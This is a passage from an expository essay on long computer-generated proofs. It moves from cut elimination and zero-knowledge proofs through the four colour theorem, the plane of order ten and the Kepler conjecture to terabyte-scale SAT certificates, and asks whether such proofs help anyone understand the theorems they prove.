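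In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that lemmas are never necessary in pure logic, because any proof with cuts can be converted into one without cuts. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, gives a version of the argument. If the lemma is "B implies D", one can replace the cut with cuts on the simpler statements B and D. If the proofs on either side don't yet use the lemma's outermost connective, one moves the cut up, towards the start of the proof. Each step simplifies the lemmas or shortens the proofs above the cut, so the process ends. In the ladder proof, removing Lemma 10 leaves two uses of Lemma 9, at rungs 0 and 512. Removing Lemma 9 leaves four uses of Lemma 8, and so on up to 1,024 uses of the climbing rule.

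Every formula in a cut-free proof is part of the theorem or its assumptions, apart from the terms substituted for variables. The proof therefore contains no outside ideas, much like the entries in McCarthy's contest for the least creative proof.

More abstract lemmas shorten proofs far more. A number j is a jump if, from any rung x, one can reach x + j. If j is a jump, so is 2j. A number k is a boost if any jump doubled k times is still a jump. So 1 is a boost, and if k is a boost, so is 2k, since one can apply the boost twice. Ten doublings, starting from 1, show that 1,024 is a boost. Since 1 is a jump, so is 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. Each further layer of definitions adds another exponential.

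Richard Statman in 1979 and Vladimir Orevkov in 1982 found sequences of theorems that exploit such layers. *Unsound Inferences Make Proofs Shorter* (2016) recounts that the proofs with cuts in Statman's sequence grow only polynomially, while no fixed stack of exponentials bounds the length of the cut-free proofs. *The Epsilon Calculus and Herbrand Complexity* points out that this lower bound applies to every cut-free proof, so a better method of removing cuts would not avoid it. Aryal describes a logical inference, published by George Boolos in 1984, that has a proof of a few pages with lemmas but no cut-free proof short enough to write out in the physical universe.

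SAT certificates come close to being proofs without lemmas. Bryant and colleagues call the structure of these certificates "totally flat", since the same pattern of steps may recur many times with only the variables changed. They have developed a format that lets a certificate prove such a pattern once, as a lemma, and apply it wherever it fits. A program then translates the certificate into the standard format, and the translation still contains only one proof of each lemma.

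Computers can find lemmas themselves. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) gives an algorithm that searches for lemmas to shorten a cut-free proof. For one family of theorems, the shortest cut-free proofs have more than 2ⁿ steps, and the algorithm shortens them to a length proportional to n.

A lemma can help explain a proof without shortening it, and the reverse is also true. Aryal calculates that if a lemma's proof has size s and the main proof uses it u times, naming it saves space only when (u − 1)s is greater than u + 1. Most intermediate claims in Mathlib, Lean's main community library, are used only once, so naming them saves no space, though it may still show a reader where the argument is going. Proofs can also become shorter in ways that make them harder to follow. *Unsound Inferences Make Proofs Shorter* studies systems with individually invalid rules, where conditions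 on the whole proof still guarantee a valid conclusion. A reader going through such a proof line by line would meet steps that don't follow from earlier ones. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) reports that cut-free proofs in these systems can be shorter than ordinary ones by more than any fixed tower of exponentials.

### Shorter proofs from stronger assumptions

Lemmas shorten proofs within one logical system. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that moving to a stronger system can shorten proofs even more. He compared a series of arithmetic systems, each of which adds a higher level of sets to the one before. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems provable in the weaker system have a proof of some length k in the stronger one, while all their proofs in the weaker system are longer than f(k).

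A sentence that refers to its own proofs can be provable yet have no short proof. Peano arithmetic is the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. Using Gödel's methods, one can write an arithmetical sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If G had such a proof, G would be false, and checking that proof within Peano arithmetic would refute G. Peano arithmetic would then both prove and refute G, so if it is consistent, G is true and has no proof that short. G still has a longer proof in Peano arithmetic, which goes through every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and shows that none is a proof of G.

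The argument in the last paragraph is a much shorter proof, but it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so only a stronger system that does prove it can use the short argument. Here the short proof gives a reason for the result, whereas the long one checks every case.

G is artificial, but Boolos found a more natural example in 1987. His example resembles the ladder, with rung f(5, 5) as the target, where f grows extremely fast. In second-order logic, which allows statements about all properties of numbers at once, the proof takes about a page. In ordinary first-order logic, every proof has more symbols than a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. A mathematician who has a long machine-made proof can't learn from these results whether a short one exists, or which new assumption or concept would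 produce it.

### A proof that reveals only that the theorem is true

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) studied how little a convincing proof can reveal. A proof usually reveals more than the truth of the statement. For example, one can prove that a network has a tour visiting every point exactly once by showing the verifier such a tour, but then the verifier has the tour too. A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals essentially nothing to the verifier except that the statement is true.

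Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, constructed such a proof for map-like puzzles. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, called edges. The prover knows how to colour the points with three colours so that every edge joins two different colours, and wants to convince a verifier of this without revealing the colouring. Each round goes as follows:

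1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, so that, for example, every red point becomes blue, and locks each point's new colour in its own box.
2. The verifier picks an edge at random.
3. The prover unlocks the two boxes at the ends of that edge.
4. The verifier checks that they contain two different colours.

They then start again with a fresh swap. If the graph has no valid colouring, at least one edge must fail, whatever the prover puts in the boxes. With m edges, the verifier catches a cheating prover with probability at least 1/m in each round, so the prover's chance of escaping k rounds is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵏ. For a graph with 100 edges, this bound is about 37% after 100 rounds and 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. The protocol runs for m² rounds, here 10,000, which lowers the bound to about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

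In each round, the verifier sees only two different colours chosen at random, which it could have produced without the prover. It can fake a record of a round by choosing an edge, putting two different random colours in the boxes at the edge's ends and junk in the others, and running its own program to see which edge the program selects. If the program selects another edge, the verifier discards the attempt and tries again. This takes about m attempts per round, where m is the number of edges. In the digital version, encryption replaces the boxes, and if the encryption is secure, no efficient program can tell the fake record from a real one.

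The formal definition generalises this idea by requiring that, for every efficient verifier, including one that breaks the rules to extract information, some efficient program can produce an indistinguishable record of the conversation without the prover's help. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length. If the verifier can efficiently work something out from the conversation, it could also have done so efficiently without it, given only that the statement is true.

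The method extends beyond colouring. *Notes for Miscellaneous Lectures* explains that any mathematical statement can be translated into a statement about colouring a graph, and a proof of either into a proof of the other. Blum (1987), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, showed that anyone with a formal proof of a theorem can give a zero-knowledge proof that they have one, as long as they state a limit on its length. In Blum's version, a cheat has at most an even chance of surviving each round, and so less than one chance in a million of surviving 20. The verifier becomes convinced of the theorem without seeing any step of its proof, but can't use a record of the exchange to convince anyone else, because the record could have been faked.

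Zero-knowledge proofs are the clearest example in mathematics of being convinced without understanding. But the verifier gets overwhelming evidence rather than certainty, and the method relies on secure encryption, which nobody has proved exists.

"Knowledge" here also covers only what someone could not have computed efficiently alone. An efficient algorithm can decide whether dominoes cover a given board, so explaining the colouring argument for the chessboard conveys no knowledge in this sense, even though that argument makes people understand the result. A proof can thus be zero-knowledge and still explain its theorem.

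Blum's prover hides the proof on purpose, but readers of a published Lean proof can inspect every step. They can look for patterns, replace parts and search for useful lemmas. A zero-knowledge proof shows that they could have become certain of the theorem without this work, but it gives no reason to think the work must fail.

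## Exhaustive computations: the four colour theorem, the plane of order ten and the Kepler conjecture

People can study a long machine-made proof and may eventually replace it with one they can explain. Three famous theorems have had such proofs long enough for us to see whether anyone has replaced them. Each proof at first required people to trust programs that nobody had proved correct. Case histories like these can show that something is possible, such as a theorem going fifty years without a readable proof. They can't show how often this happens, because people mostly write histories of famous problems, and they can't show that no readable proof exists.

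### Why four colours are enough

Every later proof of the four colour theorem uses the strategy of Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of 1879. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible, so that four colours are enough for any smaller map. Gonthier explains in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that one may assume exactly three borders meet at each corner. Each region gets 6 points minus its number of sides, so a pentagon gets 1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. Euler's formula for polyhedra implies that the points add up to 12, so some region has five sides or fewer.

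Suppose that region has four sides. Shrink it to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the region back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. Otherwise the neighbours are, in order, red, blue, green and yellow. Start at the red neighbour and collect every region that can be reached through red and green regions alone. If this chain misses the green neighbour, swap red and green in the chain, which turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the middle. If the chain reaches the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour frees blue for the middle. Either way, four colours are enough, so the smallest map that needs five has no four-sided region.

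Kempe used similar swaps for pentagons, but his argument fails because a pentagon can require two swaps, and the first can break up the chain that the second relies on.

Later mathematicians looked for larger groups of regions where the swaps do work. A group is a reducible configuration if an argument of this kind shows that it can't occur in a smallest counterexample. In 1913 George Birkhoff proved that a diamond of four pentagons is reducible. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every smallest counterexample contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem, because a smallest counterexample would have to contain a configuration that can't occur in it.

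To prove that a set is unavoidable, people use discharging, a method Heinrich Heesch published in 1969. Regions pass some of their points to their neighbours according to fixed rules. The total stays 12, so at least one region ends up with more than zero. A person or a program then checks every arrangement of surrounding regions that could leave a region above zero, and finds a configuration from the set in each.

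This strategy takes only a few minutes to explain, but the number of cases to check is enormous. To test a configuration, a program has to consider the possible colourings of the ring of regions around it. A ring of 14 regions has about 20 million cases, according to Gonthier's *Formal Proof*.

### Fifty years of four colour proofs

Appel and Haken's 1976 proof used nearly two thousand configurations. They later reduced this to 1,482, according to *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026). Computers spent about 1,200 hours checking reducibility. People checked unavoidability by hand, in some 10,000 cases, and this caused at least as much unease as the programs did. Readers found several small errors in the hand-checked part.

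Wolfgang Haken seems to have understood the cases better than the proof shows. In a blog post, *the four color theorem* (2009), Richard Lipton recalls that Haken could almost always see at once whether a small configuration was reducible, though a computer needed a long time to decide. Haken said that if one turned out not to be reducible, he could easily find another to replace it. That is a good reason to think the proof could survive a few mistakes, but readers don't acquire Haken's skill by reading the proof.

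In 1993 four mathematicians tried to read Appel and Haken's proof for their own peace of mind, but soon gave up. Checking reducibility alone would have meant typing in descriptions of 1,478 graphs. They decided that making their own proof would be easier and more fun, and it took them a year. *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1996) announced an unavoidable set of 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, compared with Appel and Haken's 487 rules. The full paper followed in 1997. Two independent programs tested reducibility, which took about three hours on a workstation. For unavoidability, the mathematicians wrote out some 13,000 lines of argument in a form that a computer could check in about 20 minutes. A person could check any one of these lines but could not realistically check them all.

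This proof made the theorem more certain and somewhat easier to understand. It confirmed Heesch's conjecture that one need not look beyond a region's neighbours and their neighbours, which removed a major complication. It also gave a faster way to colour maps. But the authors admit that they found most of the 32 rules by trial and error and that the rules have "no particular plan or pattern". Poincaré's complaint about steps "engendered by caprice" applies to these rules. Thomas, one of the four, wrote in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was still not fully understood.

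Their programs remained unverified. Running a program again may expose a hardware fault, but as Gonthier points out, it can't expose programmer mistakes, the most common cause of error. In 2000 he and a colleague proved in Coq, now called Rocq, that part of the code was correct. They then had to ask whether their statement of "correct" was right, and decided that they had to formalise the entire theorem. They finished in 2005.

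Gonthier wrote a program that decides whether a configuration is reducible, proved once that its positive answers are always right, and had Coq run it on each of the 633 configurations. A proof covering 20 million cases then takes three short commands, and the proof term stays small because it omits the steps of the computation. The whole development has about 60,000 lines, but a sceptic needs to read only about 230 of them, which define real numbers, maps and colourings. The sceptic must still trust Coq, a compiler and a processor, but these have many other users, so a serious fault in them is more likely to be found than one in a program written for a single theorem.

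The formal proof also produced some new mathematics. Gonthier needed a definition of a flat map that didn't rely on pictures, and the one he found appears to be new and is equivalent to Euler's formula. He concluded that formal proof "compels us to understand why a proof works". That is fair for the parts he had to rethink, but he took the list of 633 configurations as given, and his proof doesn't explain any better why that list works.

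Later proofs have used longer lists. Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) uses 2,822 configurations, all reducible by colour swaps alone, without replacing any configuration with a smaller one. Inoue and colleagues, in a paper revised in October 2026, use more than 8,200. They also prove that a large map contains reducible configurations or similar weak spots almost everywhere, including in wide areas where every region ends up with zero points. An algorithm can work on many of these places at once, which lets it colour a map of n regions in time proportional to n log n.

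Inoue and colleagues want people to read their argument, which aims to explain why there are so many of these places. They leave the case-checking to programs, which sort more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods into manageable groups and check them in a couple of hours on 256 processor cores. They remark that no human needs to look at the configurations. They didn't produce a formal proof, because that would require a proof assistant with an accepted formal account of C++. So the newest result in this line of work again depends on unverified code, although the four colour theorem itself no longer does.

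Nobody has yet found a proof of the four colour theorem that people can check without a computer. *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) gives the first new proof in 111 years that Birkhoff's diamond is reducible. The same method would still have to deal with the other 632 configurations one at a time. But if it worked for a single pentagon, it would complete Kempe's original proof and make the long lists of configurations unnecessary.

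### The plane of order ten

A finite projective plane is a collection of points and lines in which any two lines meet in exactly one point and any two points lie on exactly one line. A plane of order n has n² + n + 1 points, with n + 1 on every line. The plane of order 2, for example, has seven points and seven lines. Planes exist whenever n is a power of a prime, which covers every order from 2 to 9 except 6.

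The plane of order 6 is an example of how an explanation can follow an exhaustive check. In 1900 Gaston Tarry worked through cases by hand to prove a result about Latin squares, which implies that no plane of order 6 exists. In 1949 Bruck and Ryser found a general reason. If n leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 4 and is not a sum of two squares, no plane of order n exists. This rules out 6, 14, 21 and infinitely many other orders, but not 10, because 10 = 1² + 3².

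A plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines. One can record it as a table with a row for each line and a column for each point, writing 1 where the point is on the line and 0 elsewhere. Now add the rows together in every possible combination, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and let w₁₂ be the number of different results with exactly twelve 1s, and so on. Bright (2026), in *Can We Trust the Machine?*, gives the equation that these numbers would have to satisfy:

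w₁₉ = 141w₁₂ − 27w₁₅ + 7w₁₆ + 24,675

Computer searches in the 1970s and 1980s showed that w₁₂, w₁₅ and w₁₆ are all zero. A plane would therefore contain exactly 24,675 patterns with nineteen 1s. In *The Non-Existence of Finite Projective Planes of Order 10*, Lam, Thiel and Swiercz (1989) found by computer search that no such pattern could be part of a plane. Theory eliminated 21 of the 66 ways such a pattern can begin. For the other 45, their programs generated 639,624 partly filled tables and tried to complete each one. This took about 2,000 hours on a CRAY-1A supercomputer and the equivalent of 800 days on a smaller machine.

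Lam and colleagues called their findings on the plane of order ten "experimental results" and said they should not be regarded as a proof in the traditional sense. The CRAY was known to make an undetected error about once every thousand hours. After one breakdown, the operator reran the last thousand tables and found that the counts for one had changed. In *Is This Really the End?*, Lam expected two or three undetected errors overall and asked how anyone should receive a proof "almost guaranteed to contain several random errors".

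Lam argued that a random error was unlikely to have hidden a plane of order ten, because the plane would contain 24,675 patterns, each giving the search a way to find it. Even if all of them led to the same partly filled table, a random error would have only about one chance in half a million of hitting that table. If they led to several tables, errors would have to hit all of them. The argument does not cover programming mistakes, which could affect every route to the plane in the same way. To guard against those, the team could only compare two programs on a sample of cases and check that certain counts were consistent. The list of finished cases was also unreliable. After newspapers had reported the result in December 1988, the team discovered a table that the CRAY program had been unable to process, and had to complete it separately.

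Lam wrote that the result "desperately needs an independent verification", or better still a theoretical explanation. Roy verified it in 2011 with a second search, which also found no plane. In *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (2020), Bright, Cheung and colleagues translated the problem for SAT solvers, which produced about 110 tebibytes of certificates. Generating the certificates took about 17,000 processor-hours, and checking them took about 33,000.

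All three searches found no plane, but their intermediate counts differ. In eight of the 45 cases, the number of partly filled tables differs from the 1989 figure. Seven of the 1989 figures are too high, perhaps only because the program treated some equivalent tables as different and did unnecessary work. The eighth is too low, at 5,958 instead of 8,040, so the 1989 search may have missed more than 2,000 tables, any of which could in principle have led to a plane. The total from 2011 matches neither of the others. Bright also reports that the SAT solver found a partial plane with 51 columns that the 2011 search had supposedly ruled out. Bright and colleagues couldn't trace the causes because the earlier code and data are no longer available.

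So two searches with apparent mistakes reached the right answer, which gives some confidence in this theorem but not in search programs in general. A program that skips the only case containing a solution will report "nothing found", just as a correct program does when there is no solution. A certificate prevents this by accounting for every case. People must still trust the scripts that translated the geometry into clauses, and some theoretical results that nobody has formalised. Bright hoped in August 2026 that someone would eventually verify the translation in a system such as Lean.

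Lam also wished for an explanation, but Bright reports that there is still no known theoretical obstruction to a plane of order 10. Mathematicians can explain where the number 24,675 comes from, but they know only from the search that none of those patterns can exist.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the usual pyramid of cannonballs, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998, with a long text and three large pieces of computer code. Hales (2024) recounts in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that twelve referees worked on it for years before quitting, exhausted. They had checked many claims in detail, found all of them essentially correct, and were strongly convinced that the approach was right. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the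 proof without complete certification from the referees, and the full version appeared only in 2006.

The proof divides space into cells that fit the packing, which reduces the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and its near neighbours. In the later version, each neighbour has a weight that depends on its distance from the central ball. If the balls have radius 1, the weight falls steadily from 1 when the centres are 2 apart, where the balls touch, to 0 when they are 2.52 apart. The crucial claim, which limits crowding, is that the weights never add up to more than 12. Any exception would give a network of neighbouring balls that satisfies a long list of conditions. One program lists all such networks, another shows that no real balls could form any of them, and a third proves the inequalities that the argument needs.

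Frustrated with the refereeing, Hales announced in 2003 that he would produce a formal proof instead. The project, called Flyspeck, finished in 2014 and published its official account in a journal in 2017. It took about 20 years of work in total, by groups in Pittsburgh, Munich, Hanoi and elsewhere, and produced about half a million lines of proof scripts. The proof has four parts:

| Part | Proof assistant | Time to check |
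|---|---|---|
| The text of the argument | HOL Light | About 5 hours |
| The list of possible networks | Isabelle | Less than a day |
| Ruling out each network | HOL Light | Less than a day |
| Nearly a thousand inequalities | HOL Light | About 5,000 processor-hours |

No single proof assistant has checked all four parts of the Kepler proof. The statement about the list of networks was translated by hand from Isabelle to HOL Light, where it is an assumption. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

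Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that they corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the proof of what they call the main estimate, the hardest part of the original text. They also found a bug in the program that listed the networks. It hadn't affected the 1998 proof, but it left two networks out of an early draft of the new one. So the referees had been right about the approach and right that they couldn't vouch for every step.

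Nobody has formally verified the 1998 proof itself, because Hales replaced most of it. When he tried to describe more precisely the original way of dividing space, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a simpler division, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it in a text of about 300 pages. Week after week he asked himself whether to improve the mathematics or formalise what he had, and until near the end improving it was always the better choice.

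The text became easier to follow partly because computers took over more of the work. The list of networks grew from 2,771 in the first formal version to 18,762, and the program went through two billion graphs instead of 20 million to produce it. Still, the shorter text has been useful to people. The limit on crowding, for instance, has helped to solve two other open problems in geometry. Avigad judges understanding by what people can do with a proof, and by that standard this is progress, even though nobody can read the part that rules out the networks.

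A later criticism concerns what Flyspeck proved. The formal statement avoids defining density. It says that for every packing there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of ball centres within distance r of the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr².

Dividing by r³ gives the usual conjecture. The left side becomes the fraction of a large sphere that the balls fill, apart from an edge effect that vanishes as the sphere grows. The right side becomes π/√18 + c/r, which approaches π/√18. Kallel and El Louadi object, correctly, that the formal statement is a substitute for the real one and that someone has to check the connection informally, though here the check is short.

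They also object that c may depend on the packing, while the intended theorem needs one constant for all packings. They rely on Scharf (2017), who raised the point in *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"*. But Kepler's conjecture is about the density of an infinite packing in the limit, and for that each packing can have its own constant. A common constant is needed to limit how many balls fit in a container of a given size. The formal statement is useless for this, since for any finite packing one could choose c to be the number of balls. Scharf worked through the proof and calculated a constant that works for all packings, which Hales gives as 24,373. Hales and colleagues had also stated in 2015 that they had formalised the weaker version. The episode is therefore a poor example of a hidden mistake, although it shows that two statements can look almost the same and have different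 uses.

No readable proof had replaced the computations when Hales wrote his retrospective, in which he suggested many ways to make them faster. A bound that László Fejes Tóth conjectured in 1953, on a weighted combination of the cells around each ball, might lead to a simpler proof, because Kepler's conjecture follows from it by a short argument. Hales finds the bound plausible, but it remains unproved. A known algorithm could in principle decide whether a slightly modified version holds, but the computation is far too large to run.

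## SAT certificates of gigabytes to petabytes

The 1989 search for a projective plane of order ten gave other mathematicians only programs and counts to check. SAT solvers produce certificates that others can check, and since 2014 people have used these solvers to settle several well-known problems. Some of the certificates are among the longest proofs ever produced, at up to two petabytes, and it is not clear that anyone learns anything from them.

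### A certificate checked by hand

In *The Science of Brute Force*, Heule and Kullmann use a small puzzle to show how solvers work. The puzzle is whether each number from 1 to 9 can be coloured red or blue so that no three different numbers of the same colour satisfy a + b = c. This works for the numbers up to 8 if 1, 2, 4 and 8 are red and the rest are blue.

The formula has one variable per number, which is true if the number is red. There are 16 sums, from 1 + 2 = 3 to 4 + 5 = 9. Each gives two clauses, one requiring at least one of its three numbers to be red and the other requiring at least one to be blue. That makes 32 clauses, and 512 possible colourings. As with the dominoes on the chessboard, a solver learns clauses from its dead ends instead of trying them all. Here is a certificate of four clauses that rules out every colouring:

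1. 1 is blue.
2. 4 is red.
3. 3 is red.
4. The empty clause.

To check clause 2, suppose that 4 is blue. Since 1 is also blue, 3 and 5 must be red (1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 4 = 5). Then 2 and 8 must be blue (2 + 3 = 5 and 3 + 5 = 8), so 6 and 9 must be red (2 + 4 = 6 and 1 + 8 = 9). But now 3 + 6 = 9 is entirely red, so 4 can't be blue.

For clause 3, suppose 3 is blue. Then 2 is red (1 + 2 = 3), 6 is blue (2 + 4 = 6), and 7 and 9 are red (1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9), so all three numbers in 2 + 7 = 9 are red.

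The empty clause follows without any further assumption. With 1 blue and 3 and 4 red, 7 must be blue because 3 + 4 = 7. Then 6 must be red because 1 + 6 = 7, which forces 2 and 9 to be blue because 2 + 4 = 6 and 3 + 6 = 9. The numbers in 2 + 7 = 9 are then all blue, which is a contradiction.

Clause 1 does not follow from the formula. It relies on symmetry. If some colouring worked with 1 red, swapping the two colours would give one that works with 1 blue. The standard certificate format permits clauses that exclude some solutions but not all. Without the symmetry, the certificate would have six clauses, because it would repeat the same reasoning with the colours swapped.

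Clause learning works well when a short refutation exists. A hard problem may have none at the start, so people first split it into cases, such as "1 and 3 are both blue", and keep splitting until each case is easy. To choose where to split, a program tries a colour for a number and measures how much this simplifies the remaining clauses. Separate processors can then solve the cases in parallel. The certificate must also show that the cases cover every possibility.

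### Pythagorean triples

A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers that satisfy a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the positive whole numbers can each be given one of two colours so that no triple is all one colour. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that they cannot, because such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

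The encoding works as in the puzzle, and for 7,825 it gives 18,944 clauses. Heule and his co-authors dropped any triple containing a number that is in no other triple, because that number can be coloured last. Repeating this left 14,672 clauses. They then fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that occurs most often, and split the problem into exactly a million cases. They first estimated the job at 300,000 processor-hours. After they tuned the splitting method by hand, it took about 35,000, or two days on 800 processors.

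The certificate takes up almost 200 terabytes, which is too much to share, so the published version is a 68-gigabyte file that describes the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the full certificate in about 13,000 processor-hours, and checking the certificate takes another 16,000.

The computation also gave a partial explanation of why the colouring fails at 7,825. Once 2,520 has its colour, another 2,303 numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 always share one colour, while 625 and 7,800 share the other. But

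5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² = 625² + 7,800²,

so neither colour is available for 7,825. Anyone can check these two sums with a calculator. Why those four numbers must have those colours is something people know only from the search. Heule and colleagues describe a solver's proof as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

Programs that check such certificates quickly are complicated and could contain bugs too. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) addressed this in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* by splitting the work between two programs. An ordinary program adds hints to the certificate that identify which earlier clauses justify each new one. A much simpler checker, which they proved correct in Coq, then follows the hints. A wrong hint can make the check fail but can't make the checker accept a false result. They regenerated the Pythagorean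 certificate, which took up 175 terabytes without hints and 389 terabytes with them. Their checker confirmed all million cases in 2,608 processor-days and never needed more than 67 megabytes of memory.

A SAT certificate proves the theorem only if the encoding is correct. The checker confirms that a formula has no solution, but if the program that wrote the formula added one wrong clause, the formula might have no solution for that reason alone. In this case the encoding program is 19 lines of C, which is short enough for a person to read.

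### When the encoding needs its own proof

Other problems need more elaborate encodings. In the 1930s Esther Klein, Paul Erdős and George Szekeres began studying which polygons must appear among points scattered on a plane. Heule and Manfred Scheucher used a SAT solver to show that any 30 points, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside it. Some sets of 29 points contain no such hexagon.

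Points can lie in infinitely many positions, so instead of coordinates the formula records only whether the path through each triple of points turns left or right. The encoding also uses symmetry to assume that the points come in a convenient order. Someone has to prove that the turns determine which hexagons are convex and empty, and that the assumed order excludes no important cases.

*Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024) gives both proofs in Lean. The work took about 300 hours and 4,700 lines, of which roughly 1,550 deal with the encoding and symmetry. It also simplified the symmetry argument considerably and corrected a point in the earlier account. People can read and reuse this part of the proof, unlike the solver's part.

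Symmetry also mattered in Keller's conjecture, which says that if equal cubes fill space without gaps, two of them must share a complete face. By 2002 mathematicians had settled it in every dimension except seven. It could fail in dimension seven only if one of three graphs contained 128 points that were all joined to one another. In 2019 Brakensiek, Heule, Mackey and Narváez used a SAT solver to show that none does, producing a certificate of about 200 gigabytes.

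The largest certificate comes from a problem that is easy to encode. Issai Schur proved a century ago that, for any fixed number of colours, you can colour the whole numbers from 1 only up to some limit without giving a, b and c the same colour in some sum a + b = c. Unlike in the puzzle, a and b may be equal here. *Schur Number Five* (2017) shows that the limit for five colours is 160. The certificate is over two petabytes even when compressed, and *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) reports that checking it with a formally verified checker took about 36 processor-years.

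Newer tools connect the certificate to the theorem more directly. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) describes a program that checks a certificate while the solver is producing it and turns the result into a Lean theorem, so nobody has to store the whole file. If the encoding is also written in Lean, people can prove it correct there. *Verified Certificates via SAT and Computer Algebra Systems* (2025) revisits two known results: any 28 people include three mutual acquaintances or eight mutual strangers, and any 36 include three mutual acquaintances or nine mutual strangers.

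Some certificates still contain steps that a checker must take on trust. The search in *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) had to list every solution of a formula. Whenever the solver found one, a program added a clause to exclude it so the solver would look for another. Such a clause does not follow from the earlier ones, so the certificate marks it as trusted.

### The Erdős discrepancy problem

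In the 1930s Erdős conjectured that every infinite sequence of +1s and −1s has infinite discrepancy. The discrepancy of a sequence is the largest total, ignoring sign, that you can get by picking a step d and adding the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, stopping at any point. In the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, …, the totals for step 1 never exceed 1, but step 2 picks out only −1s, so its totals grow in size without limit. Erdős offered $500 for a solution.

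A short argument by hand shows that the discrepancy must exceed 1. Suppose it doesn't, and the first term is +1. The second must be −1 to cancel it. The fourth must cancel the second, so it is +1, and then the third must be −1. The same reasoning determines every term up to the twelfth. But the terms in positions 3, 6, 9 and 12 are then −1, +1, −1 and −1, which add up to −2. The longest sequence of discrepancy 1 therefore has 11 terms.

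Discrepancy 2 is much harder. In 2010 Polymath5, an online collaboration started by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, found sequences of 1,124 terms with this discrepancy. Its participants doubted that a search could settle the matter. In *Erdős and Arithmetic Progressions*, Gowers (2015) saw the length of these sequences as one reason the problem was hard. A proof that discrepancy always grows must avoid proving that 1,000 terms force a discrepancy of 3, because that is false.

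Konev and Lisitsa (2014), in *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture*, found a ±1 sequence of 1,160 terms with discrepancy 2 and proved that no such sequence has 1,161 terms. The solver took about six hours to produce a 13-gigabyte certificate, whose size they compared to that of Wikipedia.

Konev and Lisitsa also tried to learn something from the refutation. A checker can report which of the original clauses a refutation used. Steps up to 387 can matter in a sequence of 1,161 terms, since larger steps pick out fewer than three terms, but they found that steps up to 358 were enough for the contradiction. They didn't know whether this would help anyone find a human proof.

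In a second paper, *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdős Discrepancy Properties* (2014), they used a more economical encoding, following a suggestion from Donald Knuth, and reduced the certificate to 1.67 gigabytes. They hoped a smaller certificate would make it easier to find patterns and lemmas. They also studied completely multiplicative sequences, in which the term in position mn is the product of the terms in positions m and n. The longest one with discrepancy 3 has 127,645 terms.

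Tao proved the whole conjecture in *The Erdős discrepancy problem* (September 2015), nineteen months after the first certificate. His proof starts from a Polymath5 result that it is enough to consider a generalised, random version of completely multiplicative sequences. Completely multiplicative sequences are simpler because their totals for step d are the same as those for step 1, apart from a possible change of sign. Running totals can stay small only if nearby terms are correlated. A theorem Tao had recently proved, related to a breakthrough by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł, implies that such a correlation requires the sequence to resemble certain repeating patterns. The last step extends another Polymath5 argument to show that the totals of these sequences also grow without limit.

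An example from Tao's paper illustrates the last step. The repeating pattern +1, −1, 0 is completely multiplicative, and its running total never exceeds 1, but Erdős's problem does not allow zeros. If the third term becomes +1 and the multiplication rule determines the other terms that were zero, the running total after n terms is the number of 1s in n when written in base 3. It is 3 after 13 terms (111 in base 3) and 4 after 40 terms (1111), so without the zeros the total has no upper limit.

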